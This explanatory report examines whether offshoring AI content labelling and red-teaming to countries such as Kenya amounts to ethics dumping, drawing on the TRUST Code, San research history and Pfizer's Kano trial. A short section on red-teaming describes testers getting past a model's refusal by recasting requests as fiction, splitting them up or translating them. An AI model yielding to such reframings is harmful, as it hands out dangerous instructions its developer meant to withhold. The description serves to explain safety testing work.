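# Offshoring AI Red-Teaming and Data Labelling to Lightly Regulated Jurisdictions

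## What the work is and what ethics dumping means

The filters that keep violent, sexual and hateful material out of chatbots and social media depend on people who have read or viewed such material and sorted it. AI companies pay for this work, and they also pay people to provoke their models into producing such material so that engineers can correct the fault before the public finds it. Much of this work goes to countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, where wages are lower and workers often have less protection than in the client's own country. In research ethics, ethics dumping means exporting a practice that the exporter's own country would refuse on ethical grounds to a poorer or less protected setting. The term developed around medical trials and field studies, so applying it to AI requires some justification.

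This report concerns data workers, meaning anyone paid to label, moderate, rate or write material used to build or test AI systems. Harmful-content labelling means reading or viewing disturbing material and tagging it so that a model can learn to detect or avoid it. Content moderation means deciding whether users' posts stay on a platform. Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the weakness.

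### From a harmful post to a working filter

When someone posts a threat against an ethnic minority on a public forum, an AI company or its contractor may collect the post along with many thousands of others, remove duplicates and load the batch into a labelling tool. A worker reads the post against written instructions that define the categories and cover difficult cases, such as a slur used jokingly among friends or a news report that quotes a threat. The worker chooses a category and often adds a severity grade. A quality analyst checks some of the labels and sends back those that look wrong.

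The post and its label then go into the training data for a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that a text is, say, a threat. An untrained classifier does little better than guess. Training runs through the labelled examples and computes a penalty for each, commonly −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* falls towards 0. After each batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal weights slightly to reduce the penalty. With enough examples, the classifier picks out threats that no worker has seen. Engineers test it on labelled texts held back from training, then choose a cut-off probability above which the system blocks a text. A low cut-off blocks more threats, but it also blocks news reports and history lessons, so workers must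 also label harmless texts that resemble harmful ones.

A company can use the finished filter to remove harmful passages from a new model's training text, or to screen users' prompts and the model's answers. Labelling continues after the filter is finished because slang changes and models encounter new situations. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study published by the German government's development agency, describes a cycle of collection, annotation and evaluation that restarts whenever a model's performance drifts. Images go through the same steps and can require closer attention than text. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, told AFP, the French news agency, that labellers have to zoom in on dead people's wounds to draw outlines around them.

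Content moderators also produce training data, often as a by-product of their work. Each decision to remove a post is also a label, and platforms train their detection systems on such decisions, according to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026). Of the 78 moderators who answered the study's questionnaire, 18 had also done data labelling. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites a former moderator who read up to 700 sexually explicit and violent pieces of text a day.

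### A red-team exchange

Red-teamers take a working model and try to make it break its developer's rules. A tester might be told to obtain instructions for a dangerous act. If the model refuses a direct request, the tester rewrites it as a scene in a novel, splits it into harmless-looking questions or translates it into another language, until the model answers. The tester then saves the exchange and records which rule the answer broke, how serious the breach is and which trick produced it.

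To repair the model, the same worker or another one then writes the answer it should have given, or compares several answers and picks the best. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) describes annotators judging competing answers for accuracy, tone, ethical norms and harm. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers train a second model on these choices. It gives every answer a score *r*, fitted so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). The engineers then adjust the main model towards answers with high scores. Finally, the testers try the original trick again, along with variations on it, because a repair that covers only one wording gives little protection. They also check that the model still answers harmless questions.

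Labellers mostly review material that somebody else has made, while red-teamers have to think up and write their own prompts and then read the model's responses.

### Between the client and the worker

The client company seldom employs the people who do the work. Some work in the supervised offices of an outsourcing firm, which usually hires them on short contracts and sells their labour to the client. Others find tasks through an online platform that treats them as independent contractors and pays by the task. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva searched company publications, press reports and union statements and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 such intermediaries. Twenty of the 30 are based in the United States, although much of the work is done elsewhere. The count is probably too low, since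 Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they use.

Clients have considerable power over these firms. According to Silva, a single client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of an intermediary's revenue, while the client spreads its orders over several suppliers and can move them. When workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have said that the intermediary was the employer. Workers may not know which company they are working for. Du and Okolo report that Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, an American company that supplies data to the large technology firms.

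Developers publish little about the chain. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, notes that the labellers in a 2022 Anthropic study all lived in the United States. For its Claude 3 models, Anthropic said only that it works with several data work platforms, which manage the workers, and that the tasks include adversarial testing, another name for red-teaming. In a later document, quoted by ConductAtlas, which compares platforms' policies, Anthropic promises fair pay and safe workplace practices "regardless of location". The standards are in procurement contracts that the public cannot read. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human judgements on model answers, shows that fuller disclosure is possible. It includes a table of its annotators' countries, in which India accounts for about a fifth of those who judged computer code. The dataset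 does not specialise in harmful material, for which a list of countries would matter more.

Workers' contracts can conceal what the job involves. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, obtained some of these contracts through the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union law that entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds on them. Five workers in Kenya and Nigeria sent requests to two outsourcing firms, Teleperformance of Paris and Sama of San Francisco. Four received contractual documents and one received no contract. Teleperformance's documents listed two content moderators as customer service representatives, and one of them had been told when hired that the job would involve only translation. A Sama document on the scope of the work mentioned "monitoring reports of abuse on the site" but never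 used the words "content moderation" or warned about traumatic material.

Sama's confidentiality agreement covered information about employees and the company's operations, bound the worker for five years after leaving, and allowed the company to seek a court order against anyone who talked. Some secrecy is justified, because posts under review contain private details and a published rulebook would help people evade it. Neither reason justifies secrecy about the length of a shift or the quality of the counselling. In Pidoux and colleagues' questionnaire, 42 of 63 respondents named strict confidentiality agreements as a problem and 52 named fear of reprisal. A union circulated the questionnaire and most respondents had left their jobs, so these shares may be too high. The contracts come from only five requests, but the companies supplied them, so their wording is hard to dispute.

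### How many people, and where

Nobody has counted the people who label harmful content, and the large figures in circulation are for other groups. World Bank researchers Datta, Rong and colleagues (2023) estimated that there were 154 to 435 million online gig workers, a group that includes freelancers of every sort. But Du and Okolo report the Bank's estimate as 150 to 430 million "data laborers".

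That range is wide because the estimates use different methods and definitions. The lower figure is based on web scraping and site traffic, counts registered workers and, according to a summary of the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, leaves out China. The upper figure comes from a web survey in 17 countries. The survey found 132.5 million people whose main occupation is gig work, and the total reaches 435 million only when secondary and marginal workers are added. Marginal workers spend less than ten hours a week on gig work and earn less than a quarter of their income from it. An earlier study used revenue and worker data from five leading platforms to reach an estimate of 48 million for 2013. The World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?* estimates that almost 156 million people do microwork, which consists of small digital tasks. This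 category is closer to data work but still too broad, since it also includes social media marketing.

All these numbers overstate data work, and they probably also omit some of it, because a moderator on the payroll of an outsourcing firm in Nairobi is not an online gig worker. Of the 67 people who told Pidoux and colleagues where they worked, 37 worked only on site. Company records do not fill the gap. The same study lists one outsourcing firm with 3,047,956 employees, more than any private company in the world is known to have. The researchers also found no official statistics on data workers anywhere in Africa.

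National figures are smaller. Oxford Economics estimates that nearly 200,000 people in the United States earned money from annotation in 2024, after correcting for those who work on several platforms. Scale AI, which sells annotation, commissioned the study. GIZ reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines moderate content for Western platforms. Nobody can yet say what fraction of either group handles violent or sexual material.

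The locations of this work are better known than its total size. GIZ names India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, then the Philippines, Indonesia, Vietnam and Malaysia, and in Africa chiefly Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa, with Venezuela and Argentina prominent in Latin America. Pidoux and colleagues traced 17 firms, ten of which had active operations in a total of 43 African countries. People in richer countries do this work too. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) found that slightly over two thirds of the French platform workers it studied had another job, because data tasks pay too little to live on in France. Since rich countries also allow the work at home, any charge of ethics dumping has to concern the conditions under which people do it.

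### The origin of "ethics dumping" and its rival senses

The European Commission introduced the term "ethics dumping" in December 2013, in a call for proposals under Horizon 2020, its research funding programme. It wanted projects that would reduce the risk of European researchers running studies abroad that would be ethically unacceptable in Europe. One project funded under the call, TRUST, later wrote a code of conduct against the practice.

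Ethics dumping can be deliberate, as when a researcher knowingly takes a study forbidden at home to a country where those rules do not apply. It can also be unknowing, when a researcher works in an unfamiliar place and does not know enough to see what is wrong there. The unknowing form fits a long supply chain fairly well, since a client may order a million labels at a fixed price and never learn whether the contractor offers counselling. If the client could have asked and chose not to, its ignorance is a poor excuse, and the case falls between the two forms.

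"Dumping" comes from trade, where a large company sells below its rivals' prices until it has driven them out of a market. Ethics dumping and social dumping both borrow the word, but social dumping concerns labour costs. It happens when an employer moves work to a place where wages and social protection are cheaper. In *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, the sociologist Casilli (2023) uses the term for online gig work that drifts into less protected labour markets. Social dumping can occur without ethics dumping, as it may when a company pays its moderators in Kenya local wages but gives them every safeguard it gives in Dublin. Ethics dumping can also occur without any saving on pay. If the company paid Dublin wages in Nairobi but dropped the safeguards, it would still be exporting a practice that it could not defend at home.

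Writers on AI have applied "ethics dumping" to other practices. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) uses it for beta-testing unfinished systems on real users in countries chosen for their weak safeguards. Its example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. The paper separately discusses people who label data in places with limited labour laws, under the heading "ghost workers", and acknowledges that such work can also bring income and flexibility.

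Bélisle-Pipon and Victor (2024), in *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, move further from the term's original meaning. They use it for cases where developers, guideline writers, institutions and regulators shift responsibility to users, who are left with ethical problems they have no means of solving. One of their cases is OpenAI's decision not to watermark ChatGPT's text, which left teachers, editors and others to work out for themselves what a machine had written. Ethics dumping in this sense can happen within a single country, and the paper says little about data workers.

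Neither usage settles whether labelling in Nairobi is ethics dumping. The Commission's definition comes closer because it concerns exporting practices that the home country would reject. But it refers to research, and people dispute whether data work counts as research.

### What "lightly regulated" means

A lightly regulated jurisdiction is a country that protects workers or research subjects less than the client's country does. The written law itself may be weaker. AFP reports that Kenya has no law on data annotation. In South Asia, according to GIZ, platforms classify workers as independent contractors, which excludes them from the minimum wage.

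Elsewhere the law exists but employers ignore it. Pidoux and colleagues say that national law in every country they surveyed sets a standard eight-hour day, yet 38 of the 62 people who answered said they worked longer.

A worker may also be unable to hold the client liable even where the law is good and the courts are willing to hear the case. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026) recounts that when Kenyan moderators sued Sama and Meta, the companies contested the court's jurisdiction, but the High Court rejected the objection. A 2024 Kenyan bill would shield technology companies from liability for how their contractors treat workers. *Fragmented Responsibility* treats the bill as already law, while *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* calls it a proposal. If such a shield took effect, a worker could win only against the contractor, which the client can replace.

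Workers can sometimes use foreign law to fill gaps in local law. Working with Tighanimine and colleagues, some workers used a European statute to recover their contracts. They could invoke it because Teleperformance is headquartered in Paris and Sama has offices in the Netherlands.

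## The TRUST Code and the San Code

The workers who recovered their contracts through European data law could do so only because their employers had European offices. Research funders can apply a standard abroad more easily, since they can refuse to pay for a study that doesn't meet it. The European Commission has applied the TRUST Code this way since 2018. The code, from the TRUST project, consists of 23 articles against ethics dumping. It governs research and does not mention commercial data work, but its rules can serve as tests for other kinds of work. San communities in southern Africa and sex workers in Nairobi, whom scientists had studied for decades, helped write it.

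### How the San came to write a code

About 100,000 San live in southern Africa, mostly in Botswana, Namibia and South Africa. Geneticists seek them out because they may descend from some of the earliest modern humans, and other researchers study their hunter-gatherer heritage. Until the 1990s they lived in small, scattered groups without a common organisation, so nobody could refuse researchers on behalf of all San.

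In 2010 a team published a study based on the DNA of four San individuals. San leaders found some of its conclusions "private, pejorative, discriminatory and inappropriate". When they asked how the team had obtained consent, the researchers refused to give details and replied that ethics committees had approved the project. This missed the leaders' point that conclusions about San ancestry concern everyone who shares it, not just the four people who can consent to a study of their own DNA. *Equitable Research Partnerships* (Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues, 2019) lists the case as an example of ethics dumping.

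By then the San had organisations that could object. A regional body founded in 1996 drew up a contract for visiting researchers and film-makers. In 2003 the South African San Council reached an agreement with a state research council that wanted to commercialise Hoodia, a desert plant the San traditionally chewed to hold off hunger. The research council agreed to give the San part of the proceeds. This is benefit sharing, which means giving a fair part of what a project yields to those who bore its burdens or supplied its knowledge.

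The old contract's one weakness was that researchers filled it in after they had designed their study. At three workshops in 2016, San delegates and outside experts prepared a code that would involve the San from the choice of the research question onwards. The Council launched it in Cape Town on 2 March 2017, as GroundUp's *San Council launches code of ethics for researchers* reported.

The South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017) has five headings: respect, honesty, justice and fairness, care, and process. The delegates chose to include past wrongs in the text. Researchers had photographed breastfeeding mothers in disregard of San customs, offered bribes, and published a biased paper after putting leading questions to young San trainees. Others had exaggerated their lack of funds to avoid providing any benefit. Researchers are now to come "through the door, not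 the window", as the San leader Andries Steenkamp put it, by following the San's own approval process.

The San can refuse to work with an institution whose researchers break the code, and in extreme cases they may list offenders in a "black book". Refusal can be effective because geneticists who want to study San DNA cannot get it from anyone else. It is less effective when individuals take part for cash without telling the Council, a problem the delegates raised. Data workers seldom have this kind of leverage over a client.

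There is little evidence of the San Code's effect. *The San Code of Ethics Versus International Ethical Guidelines* drew on interviews with 12 biomedical researchers in South Africa, who saw important similarities between the San Code and the main international guidelines for medical research. The study also reports San support for community involvement, although its interviews were with researchers. A commercial agreement on rooibos, the plant used for tea, is a firmer sign of the code's effect. According to TRUST's *Africa* page, the San Code's values appear prominently in the agreement, which the page describes as the largest such agreement between an industry and holders of traditional knowledge since 1992.

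### HIV research in Majengo

In 1981 Francis Plummer, a Canadian infectious disease specialist, began research at a city clinic in Nairobi. *'Relief of oppression'*, a paper he co-wrote, reports that by 1985 his programme had found HIV spreading among the sex workers it was following, many of them from the Majengo slum. The programme had also found women who stayed uninfected despite years of sex with infected clients. They made up about 5 per cent of some 2,000 women, and scientists hoped that studying their resistance would help develop a vaccine.

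The women went on selling sex while the researchers studied them, and the research depended on their exposure. Bandewar, Kimani and Lavery (2010), in *The origins of a research community in the Majengo observational cohort study*, acknowledge that this led to concerns about exploitation, but note that the cohort had survived for almost 30 years. Its survival is weak evidence that the study was fair, because a woman with no other clinic has good reason to stay. But the researchers could not simply have told the women to stop. *'Relief of oppression'* warns that an unsuccessful attempt to leave sex work can do harm.

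The women did gain medical care. A programme set up in 2008 by a Kenyan charity and the University of Manitoba offers free treatment and counselling at seven clinics to about 33,000 of Nairobi's estimated 40,000 female sex workers, according to *Factors Associated with Usage of Oral-PrEP among Female Sex Workers in Nairobi*. Stigma would otherwise keep many of them out of public clinics. The US government's AIDS programme funded the work, so the care depends on a foreign budget. Patients can decline to join studies, but Schroeder and colleagues warn that where researchers also provide care, people may believe they must take part to be treated. This can happen even if nobody pressures them.

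Sex workers who met with the TRUST project in Nairobi in 2016 asked for research results in simple language. One had received findings but had not understood them. Another asked what happened to blood samples sent abroad, because custom required the blood to be returned for burial. A delegate who called herself Sophia told GroundUp, in *Nairobi sex workers want a research code of conduct*, that the group wanted to learn from the San. She said poverty and lack of education had led the group's members into sex work.

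The data are still scientifically useful, and researchers can keep publishing from such records long after a participant's last clinic visit. *Immune resilience despite inflammatory stress promotes longevity and favorable health outcomes* used the records of 1,050 women from the cohort who did not have HIV at the start, 127 of whom later became infected.

### Drafting the TRUST Code

TRUST ran from 2015 to 2018 under Doris Schroeder, a philosopher at the University of Central Lancashire. Its 13 partner organisations included the Kenyan charity behind the Nairobi clinics, the South African San Institute and a forum of Indian ethics committees. They consulted policymakers, funders, researchers, research participants, affected communities and research ethics committees, the independent bodies that must approve studies on people before they start. About 30 bioethicists met in Mumbai, and funders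 and drug companies met in London. To reach people outside these circles, the project offered prizes of up to €2,000 for accounts of ethics dumping.

The team spent a year collecting cases and drew 88 risks from them, excluding hypothetical ones. It compared the list with existing codes only afterward, so that older codes, many shaped by American medicine, would not determine what counted as a risk. The comparison exposed gaps. For example, the team found no notable guidance on managing biological hazards in such collaborations, so it wrote Article 18.

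Two people from richer countries and two from poorer ones drafted the text, and the project credits 56 authors in all. The drafters then softened it in places at the request of outside reviewers. They added "wherever possible" to the articles on involving communities, involving local researchers and seeking local ethics review, and removed drivers from the examples of local staff who should receive fair pay. At the London meeting, funders and companies had themselves stressed that trial participants should have access to a successful drug afterwards, but the drafters left this out because the code had to suit every discipline and medical guidelines already covered it.

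### Four values and their articles

The TRUST code (2018) groups its articles under fairness, respect, care and honesty. Article 1, the first under fairness, requires researchers to work out with local partners whether a study is relevant to the place where it happens. Schroeder and colleagues describe a project to develop a genetically modified banana with extra vitamins for Uganda, where local varieties turned out to contain more. They consider this waste unethical but do not equate it with wilful exploitation. Article 3 requires researchers to report their findings to participants in a form they can understand, which the Nairobi sex workers had asked for. Article 6 calls for an agreed plan to share benefits from biological materials and traditional knowledge.

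Article 7 concerns fair pay for local support staff, such as translators and coordinators. People who label data for a research project could reasonably count as support staff. The article does not specify whether fair pay is judged against local wages or wages in the researcher's home country.

Respect covers local customs and local ethics review. Article 8 rules out a study if researchers cannot find a way of working that local people accept. Under Article 10, approval from an ethics committee at home does not replace approval from one in the host country.

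Under the heading of care, Article 12 requires consent procedures that produce real understanding, and Article 13 requires a complaints procedure that participants can use. Article 15 covers people whom a study could expose to stigma, prosecution or other personal risk. Article 19 protects researchers. Where the work threatens their health or safety, or creates "conflicts of conscience", the team, its local partners and the employers must agree a plan in advance. A moderator who has to leave up a post she finds abhorrent faces such a conflict, although the article was written for researchers and applies to her only by analogy.

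Honesty covers disclosure and privacy as well as truthfulness. Article 21 forbids researchers to use illiteracy or a language barrier as an excuse for withholding information. An employer who described content moderation as customer service, as Teleperformance's documents did, would fail that standard. Under Article 23, weak local data protection does not excuse a breach of privacy.

Article 14 is the closest the TRUST Code comes to a definition of ethics dumping. Under it, researchers should not conduct a study in a poorer country if a rich one would forbid or tightly restrict it. Some of the drafting group wanted no exceptions, while others wanted to allow them for cases such as studies of diseases that are rare in rich countries. The group settled on "comply or explain", which lets researchers and local stakeholders agree on an exception if they justify it publicly.

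Under this compromise, a sponsor can still present poverty itself as a special local condition, as happens in disputes over whether trial participants are owed the best treatment or only what is available locally. The code is stricter about animals and the environment, for which Articles 17 and 18 always require the higher of the two countries' standards. Protecting a laboratory monkey more firmly than a person looks odd but can be defended, because only the person can want a study that serves a local need.

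### What force the code has

The Commission made the code a mandatory reference document for its research programmes in August 2018. That month, a partnership that funds clinical trials in Africa announced that applicants would have to comply with it. TRUST's list of main adopters also includes national funders in the Netherlands, Poland and Estonia, and the publishers Nature Portfolio and SAGE. In 2018 the code was called the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings. It received its present name at UNESCO in 2023, according to TRUST's *The Code Story*, though the project's main page gives 2024.

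In practice the code matters mostly when researchers submit proposals. Ron Iphofen, an ethics adviser to the Commission, expected reviewers to be suspicious of proposals for research in poorer countries that failed to mention it. But reviewers assess a team's plans and may never learn whether the team followed them. The code also has little influence over companies that spend their own money. Five large drug companies commented on it, but the list of main adopters includes no drug company and none of the large AI developers. A university team that used a European grant to buy labels in Nairobi would arguably have to follow the code, while a technology company buying the same labels for a product would not.

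### Enforcement, goodwill and power

No central body investigates breaches of the TRUST Code. Each project sets up its own complaints procedure under Article 13, so participants may have to complain to the people they are complaining about. Local ethics committees could provide a check, but Schroeder and colleagues report that many in Africa lack money and expertise and face pressure from researchers and sponsors. They concede that a code cannot stop ethics dumping on its own, and they add advice on complaints procedures and fair contracts. Their stronger reply is that funders can withhold money, but this only works on those who need a grant.

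Leisinger and Chatfield (2019), in *Working Together to Make the World a Healthier Place*, sort a drug company's duties into things it must do, ought to do and can do. It must obey the law and check for harm before a trial begins. It ought to exceed the legal minimum where local law is poor, and to keep outsourcing from weakening its accountability. Charity is among the things it can do.

This scheme, by Leisinger and Chatfield, who both worked on the code, exposes a weakness in voluntary standards. A safeguard that a company must provide by law at home becomes something it merely ought to provide in a lightly regulated country, where it risks only its reputation if it fails to do so. Leisinger and Chatfield reply that good conduct serves a company's own interest and that ignorance of local conditions is never an excuse. But a company's reputation suffers only if people find out, and confidentiality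 agreements such as Sama's make that less likely. In their own example, drug companies in India have relied on more than 300 contract research organisations, and the resulting breaches include failures to seek consent and to manage side effects.

Kumar, Khosla and McCoy (2024), in *Decolonising global health research*, object that the code mainly improves individual partnerships and does not change who controls the money. They report that 82 per cent of the Gates Foundation's grant funding in 2021 went to recipients in high-income countries. A project may treat a local researcher fairly even though a foreign board chose its subject years earlier. Schroeder and colleagues accept that poverty, unequal power and colonial history lie behind many of their 88 risks, and say that researchers cannot solve poverty but can involve local people and study local needs. The objection therefore limits what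 one can expect of the code, but does not show that its rules are wrong.

The code's brevity causes other problems. Akhter-Khan, Ghai and Mayston (2024), in *Considerations for conducting psychological research in lower- and middle-income countries*, argue that the code needs adapting where local research guidelines barely exist. One of the three interviewed people about loneliness in Myanmar and had to delete a recording when a participant who had served in the army became worried about his safety. The code's drafters kept it short on purpose so that partners could agree on procedures between themselves, and they put training material online.

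Schroeder and colleagues defend the four values as global. They argue that some values are part of the concept of morality, since nobody would call a system moral if it lacked a rule against doing harm. They acknowledge that this argument does not cover every familiar principle. Buddhist ethics is firmly committed to avoiding harm, yet on one reading it has no principle of respect for individual autonomy. They hold that their four values count as global until somebody finds a similar counterexample. Even if nobody does, people who agree that fairness matters can still disagree about what wage is fair.

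### Four questions for judging a case

The articles and the two histories suggest four questions to ask about any case in medicine or AI. The first, from Article 14, is whether the practice would be accepted in the client's country. Rich countries also allow data work, so the comparison is about conditions such as hours, warnings and counselling.

It also matters whether the practice takes place in a country because protection is weaker there. Schroeder and colleagues cite a British researcher who bypassed British law by experimenting on wild-caught primates in Kenya. Other reasons for choosing a location can be innocent, such as a local disease or a language that few people speak elsewhere. Motives are hard to prove, so a practical test is whether the client would have to change or move the practice if the host country enforced the client's home rules. This test also applies to clients who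 benefited from the lack of oversight without meaning to exploit anyone.

The third question is whether people understood what they agreed to and received care. Under Articles 12 and 21, a signature is not enough if the person did not know what the work involved. Articles 15 and 19 protect people even after they have given informed consent.

The final question is whether those who bore the burden share in the benefit. Schroeder and colleagues describe a hepatitis B vaccine that researchers studied in Kenya but that Kenyans could not afford for many years afterwards. The question is harder for paid workers because a wage is already a benefit. Article 7 supports a claim to fair pay, but a claim to part of what a filter or model earns would require extending Article 6, which covers biological materials and traditional knowledge, to human judgements.

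The first two questions identify ethics dumping, and the other two help to show how badly it wronged people and whether an exception could be justified. A company that neglects its moderators equally in Dublin and Nairobi wrongs both groups, but its neglect is not ethics dumping. The Majengo research also does not seem to be ethics dumping in the strict sense. Ethics committees in rich countries also approve observational studies of people at high risk of HIV, and the epidemic gave scientists a reason to work in Nairobi that was unrelated to weak rules. The record on care improved, as the free clinics show. The women's strongest complaint is about benefit, because scientists built careers on their samples while some of the women could not even understand the results they received.

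## Pfizer's antibiotic trial in Kano, 1996

The Majengo researchers mostly observed women's health over many years. In the northern Nigerian city of Kano, the American drug company Pfizer instead tested an unapproved antibiotic on children seriously ill with meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord. Eleven of about 200 children died. Their families said nobody had told them about an experiment, while Pfizer said the parents had agreed and its drug had saved lives. The parties settled before any court decided who was right.

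### The trial and its results

The 1996 epidemic was the worst Nigeria had recorded. Pfizer's *Trovan, Kano State Civil Case*, a 2007 summary of the company's legal defence, says it killed almost 12,000 people in six months. Pfizer was then developing trovafloxacin, sold as Trovan. Deseret News' *Panel faults Pfizer in 1996 Nigerian drug trial*, a reprinted Washington Post report, says the drug could bring in up to $1 billion a year in American sales. More than 5,000 patients had already taken it in tests, and children had taken it in two dosing studies. Patients could take it by mouth, which is useful in an epidemic because injections are painful and unsterile needles spread disease.

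In April 1996, three American doctors and four Nigerian colleagues began the trial at Kano's Infectious Disease Hospital. They randomly assigned half the children to Trovan and half to ceftriaxone, an approved antibiotic known to work, and treated them for five days. Elsewhere in the hospital, the charity Doctors Without Borders was treating children for free with approved drugs.

Five children died on Trovan and six on ceftriaxone. Pfizer's 2006 statement, quoted in Pharma Manufacturing's *Pfizer responds to Washington Post article on Trovan trials in Nigeria*, gives survival rates of 94.4 per cent on Trovan, 93.8 per cent on ceftriaxone and 89.9 per cent among the hospital's other patients. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference between the two drugs is more than six percentage points either way, so the trial could not show which was better. The comparison with other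 patients is weaker still, because nobody assigned them at random and they may have arrived sicker or received less attention. The survival rates also imply that Pfizer counted only about 90 children on Trovan and 97 on ceftriaxone. *Pfizer settles with victims of Nigerian drug trial* (Lenzer, 2011) notes that the company had not reported what happened to 10 of the children.

The families accused Pfizer of deliberately underdosing the comparison drug, ceftriaxone, to make its new drug, Trovan, look better. In *Rabi Abdullahi v. Pfizer, Inc* (2009), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit assumed their allegations were true in order to decide whether the case could go ahead. Doctors gave a first injection of 100 milligrams of ceftriaxone per kilogram of body weight, then cut later doses to 33 milligrams per kilogram, a third of the recommended amount. Pfizer said that the full injections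 hurt too much and made it hard for children to walk, and that the lower dose was still about 620 times what it takes to kill the bacteria. It also cited a 2003 study sponsored by Doctors Without Borders in which a smaller total dose worked. That study makes it less likely that the reduced dose killed anyone, but Pfizer could not have relied on it in 1996. The reduced dose also meant that the trial could not show how Trovan compared with ceftriaxone at its usual dose.

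The lawsuits described survivors who were blind, deaf, paralysed or brain-damaged. JURIST's *Pfizer reaches settlement with Nigeria state in drug testing lawsuit* (2009) reports that Nigerian authorities put the number of incapacitated children at 181, which would be nearly every survivor. Meningitis causes many of the same disabilities, as Pfizer pointed out, so a survivor's deafness does not by itself show that a drug caused it. The death of Patient 0069, a ten-year-old girl, is harder to explain. She stayed on Trovan for three days while her condition worsened and died without receiving another antibiotic, although under the trial's protocol doctors were supposed to move a child to ceftriaxone if Trovan was not working.

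The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later approved Trovan for adults but never for American children. In 1999, after reports of liver failure, the FDA severely restricted the drug, and the European Union banned it.

### Consent and the ethics letter

The protocol required staff to give parents consent documents or read the documents aloud to them. The families alleged that staff did neither, in English or in Hausa, the local language, and never told them that Doctors Without Borders offered free treatment. Pfizer replied that Nigerian nurses explained the study in Hausa, told parents that participation was voluntary and obtained oral consent from all of them.

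Oral consent can be as good as a signature, especially from someone who cannot read, but it leaves no written record. A Nigerian government panel found no records showing that Pfizer had told families about the experiment. Even if the nurses said everything Pfizer described, a parent with a dying child in an overcrowded hospital could easily mistake an offer of a research drug for ordinary treatment. Knowing about the Doctors Without Borders clinic would have helped most, because parents would have seen that their child could be treated without joining the trial. The charity's staff raised their concerns with Pfizer and the local authorities at the time, according to its statement *Pfizer Falsely Claims MSF Involvement in the Company's Unethical 1996 Drug Trials*.

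Pfizer had letters from Nigerian officials. One from the national drug agency, dated 20 March 1996, allowed investigators to use the drug, but a former director of the agency told the panel that it had known nothing about the experiment. Another, from Kano's health ministry, approved Pfizer's staff "to participate in treating patients at our hospitals", which covers medical care but does not mention research.

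The letter that supposedly recorded an ethics committee's approval is less disputed. It was dated 28 March 1996, a week before the trial began, and Pfizer submitted it to the FDA, which requires proof that an ethics committee reviewed a foreign trial in advance. The hospital had no ethics committee in March 1996, and the letter's stationery did not exist until months after the trial. Abdulhamid Isa Dutse, the Kano doctor named as principal investigator, admitted to the panel that he had written the letter afterwards and backdated it.

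In 2006 Pfizer called the letter "incorrect" and said it regretted what had happened but had believed at the time that the trial followed proper procedure. A year later it argued that Nigerian law did not require an ethics committee's approval, and that neither the hospital nor a nearby teaching hospital had a formal committee. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a company with its own doctors on the wards could have found out that the committee did not exist before relying on the committee's approval.

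The panel called the study "an illegal trial of an unregistered drug" and found that Pfizer's American office had controlled it, with Dutse in charge "only by name". The government kept the report confidential for five years, until the Washington Post obtained a copy. Pfizer objected that the panel's chairman had opposed the trial and had given evidence to his own committee. This is a serious flaw in an investigation, but it does not undermine Dutse's admission or change the fact that the ethics review was missing.

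The trial looks like ethics dumping by the standard of Article 14 of the TRUST Code, which was written two decades later. American rules would have required an ethics committee to review the trial before it could go ahead in the United States. The epidemic gave Pfizer an innocent reason to choose Kano, but the company's legal defence depended on Nigerian patients lacking a protection that American patients had. If Nigeria had enforced American rules, Pfizer would have had to find a real committee or call off the trial.

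### Ten years of litigation

The Washington Post reported on the trial in December 2000. In August 2001 a group of families sued Pfizer in New York. A month later, *Pfizer Experiment Spurs Criminal Probe* (Stephens, 2001) reported that the FDA had opened a criminal inquiry. Other families sued in a federal court in Kano. The first judge lost his post, the second declined the case for personal reasons, and the families dropped it. Some of them filed a second American suit in November 2002.

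In 2002 a New York judge agreed with Pfizer that the dispute belonged in Nigeria, provided that the company accepted the jurisdiction of Nigerian courts. The families blamed corruption for the collapse of the Kano case, and the appeals court sent the question back for more evidence. In 2005 the judge dismissed both American suits. He accepted that international law forbids medical experiments without consent, but held that it did not give the families a right to sue in an American court.

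In 2007 Kano State brought criminal charges against Pfizer and sought more than $2 billion, while Nigeria's federal government sought $7 billion. Neither government asked for compensation for the children. But once these cases began, Pfizer stopped asking the appeals court to send the families' suits to Nigeria. On 30 January 2009 that court revived the American suits by two votes to one. Pfizer asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2009), and the Court refused in 2010.

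By then Pfizer had settled with Kano State. In July 2009 it agreed to pay up to $75 million, including up to $35 million for trial participants, $30 million for health projects and $10 million for the state's legal costs. Kano dropped its civil and criminal cases, and Pfizer denied any wrongdoing. Pfizer and the state each chose three of the six trustees who would decide on claims. Democracy Now! (2010) described a US diplomatic cable alleging that Pfizer had hired investigators to find damaging material on a Nigerian official during the dispute. Pfizer said that the allegations in news reports about the cable were false.

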